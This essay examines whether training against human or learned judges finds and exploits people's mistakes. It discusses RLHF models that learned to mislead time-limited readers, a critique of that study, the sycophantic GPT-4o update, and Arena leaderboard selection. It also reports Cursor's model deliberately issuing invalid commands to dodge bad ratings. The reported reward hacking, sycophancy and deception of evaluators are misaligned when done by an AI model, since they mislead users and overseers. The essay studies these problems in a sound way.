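The person who decides whether an objection was fair is also a judge, and search might find people's mistakes as it finds a network's. Most proposals for supervising AI depend on people, either to give the verdicts or to supply the labels that train a learned judge.

### Do people have adversarial examples?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that human values may have adversarial examples of their own. On this view, people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly all around it. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what people like best could in effect be searching for inputs on which their judgement fails. It might find a new addiction or an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument. Dai also saw an asymmetry between attack and defence, because a manipulator can measure success by checking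 whether the target now holds the intended belief, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is odd. Human reasoning has also worked in environments very different from those it evolved in, while classifiers fail on images almost identical to their training data. Dai accepted that people with enough time and friendly company may eventually reach the right judgement, but thought they could go wrong for a long time first, especially when intuition and reasoning err in the same direction. A third participant asked what a person's values could be wrong about if they are the standard. This is a real problem for judging values, but not for judging whether a program works.

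Reinforcement learning may be able to find human judges' mistakes, although people also seem harder to search for mistakes than networks because they are slow and expensive to query and provide no gradients. It can work without gradients, and it may not need many verdicts. Wang's frozen judges went wrong after 800 to 3,200 answers, which people could judge in 40 to 160 hours at three minutes each.

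Developers usually search against a reward model instead of human judges. People are then at risk only if the answers that fool the reward model also fool them.

### Readers with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

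For the story questions, the researchers trained models against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken |
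|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

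The 58.5% in the first row is worse than chance. If about half of that model's answers were right, people must have accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones, which would give the deceiver an advantage. In the other two rows, the verdict became less informative, but the figures don't show that falsehoods were accepted more often than truths.

After training, the models' false arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test the student tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being careless.

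### What the models could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right. When the three reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

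They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Training against the reward model based on Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the story cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that truncation is common when computing power is limited. They say they hid the story from the reward model on purpose, because people short on time can't check every answer against a long text. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

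The critics are right that the original figures can't show how much ordinary training misleads people, particularly as the paper didn't mention the missing text. But the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. The readers' verdicts also remain valid, and they show that people who had the full text of the story accepted more wrong answers from a model trained only to sound right.

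The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Search mostly produced true answers when the model could find them and the reward model could check them, but it produced persuasive falsehoods when the model could not find the truth. This agrees with the earlier calculation that search helps a deceiver most on questions the model can rarely answer honestly. Truncated stories are a bug that developers can fix, but a question too hard for both the model and its judge would create the same conditions.

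### Flattery and persuasion

Advice and political argument often have no reference answers to check against, and people can rate an answer highly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict rated those answers 0.38 points higher in quality on the study's scale. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They became 1.08 points more convinced that they had been in the right, and were less willing to repair the relationship.

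Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring how search affects accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy.

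This is some evidence that human errors favour the deceiver, which the five premises don't settle. But it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. The methods worked by getting models to give more information, and a model that makes many claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong. The study also measured changes of opinion, and a person can move towards a reasonable opinion after hearing a bad argument for it.

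People may also reward an AI for influencing them in ways they would later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and flagged those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such responses. The researchers note that this could reflect a weakness in short-term ratings or people's lasting wish to defer to someone else.

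### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

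OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release of a sycophantic model. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data.

The user trial could provide little independent evidence, because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If people overrate flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that uses the same kind of rating. The expert testers had more time than the users and a written standard to compare the model against.

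OpenAI corrected the model quickly once it was in general use. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. By then the model had reached a very large audience, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

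This shows that the second premise, that the optimizer follows the verdict and not the truth, can cause trouble in a real product. It doesn't show how much of the trouble came from search, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require comparing the model with a version trained without it, and OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

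### Choosing among 27 models

Chatbot Arena, whose votes were used to train one of Wen's reward models, also ranks chatbots. A user sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. A chatbot with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many model variants and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of answers, with human voters as the judge.

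A variant's score combines its real appeal to voters with luck in who voted. To measure the luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They do, but errors of this size are what let a company gain points by picking the highest-scoring of several equally good variants. If a company entered 27 identical copies with such margins, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

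LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but those depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and the paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's estimate is more credible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

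New votes can't remove errors that most voters share. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, where it ranked second, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena later added the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

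The Decoder reports that LMArena's general defence is that it's good to help models suit the preferences of millions of people. This holds as long as people prefer better answers. The gap between second and 32nd place suggests how much a model can gain by suiting voters' tastes, although nobody outside Meta knows how much of the gap came from selection and how much from training. The vote also didn't measure whether the experimental version was less truthful, so the case doesn't show that voters preferred false answers to true ones.

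The Arena rules of April 2026 still let companies test several anonymous variants. A score is now preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its public release. If a company lists a model before releasing it, the released version must be identical to the one tested. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but not tastes that voters share.

### Errors that somebody noticed

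Some companies now train on users' reactions almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, can release a retrained version of its coding model every five hours. The model found two ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

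Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It caught the second through monitoring and changed the reward. Both tricks exploited the rules that turned users' reactions into rewards, rather than mistakes in users' judgement. Cursor could correct those rules more easily than it could correct users' judgement.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because users are trying to get something done. In one comparison, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies to the retrained model, and its edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in their code. The argument is good when users soon run into the fault, but weaker for a security hole that nobody discovers for a year, since the user is satisfied and the edit remains in place.

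Even an obvious fault can last for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless one to an automated reward signal, not a human judge. The signal rewarded a "nerdy" personality and tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, but the increase didn't seem alarming. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had already spread to answers without the nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and developed the same habit.

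OpenAI could trace this error by counting how often a word appeared, but a persuasive wrong answer contains no such word, and a user who believes it has no reason to complain. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may miss such errors even when they read the outputs themselves, because they are also human judges. The published cases include only the failures that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to how often search succeeds against human judges.
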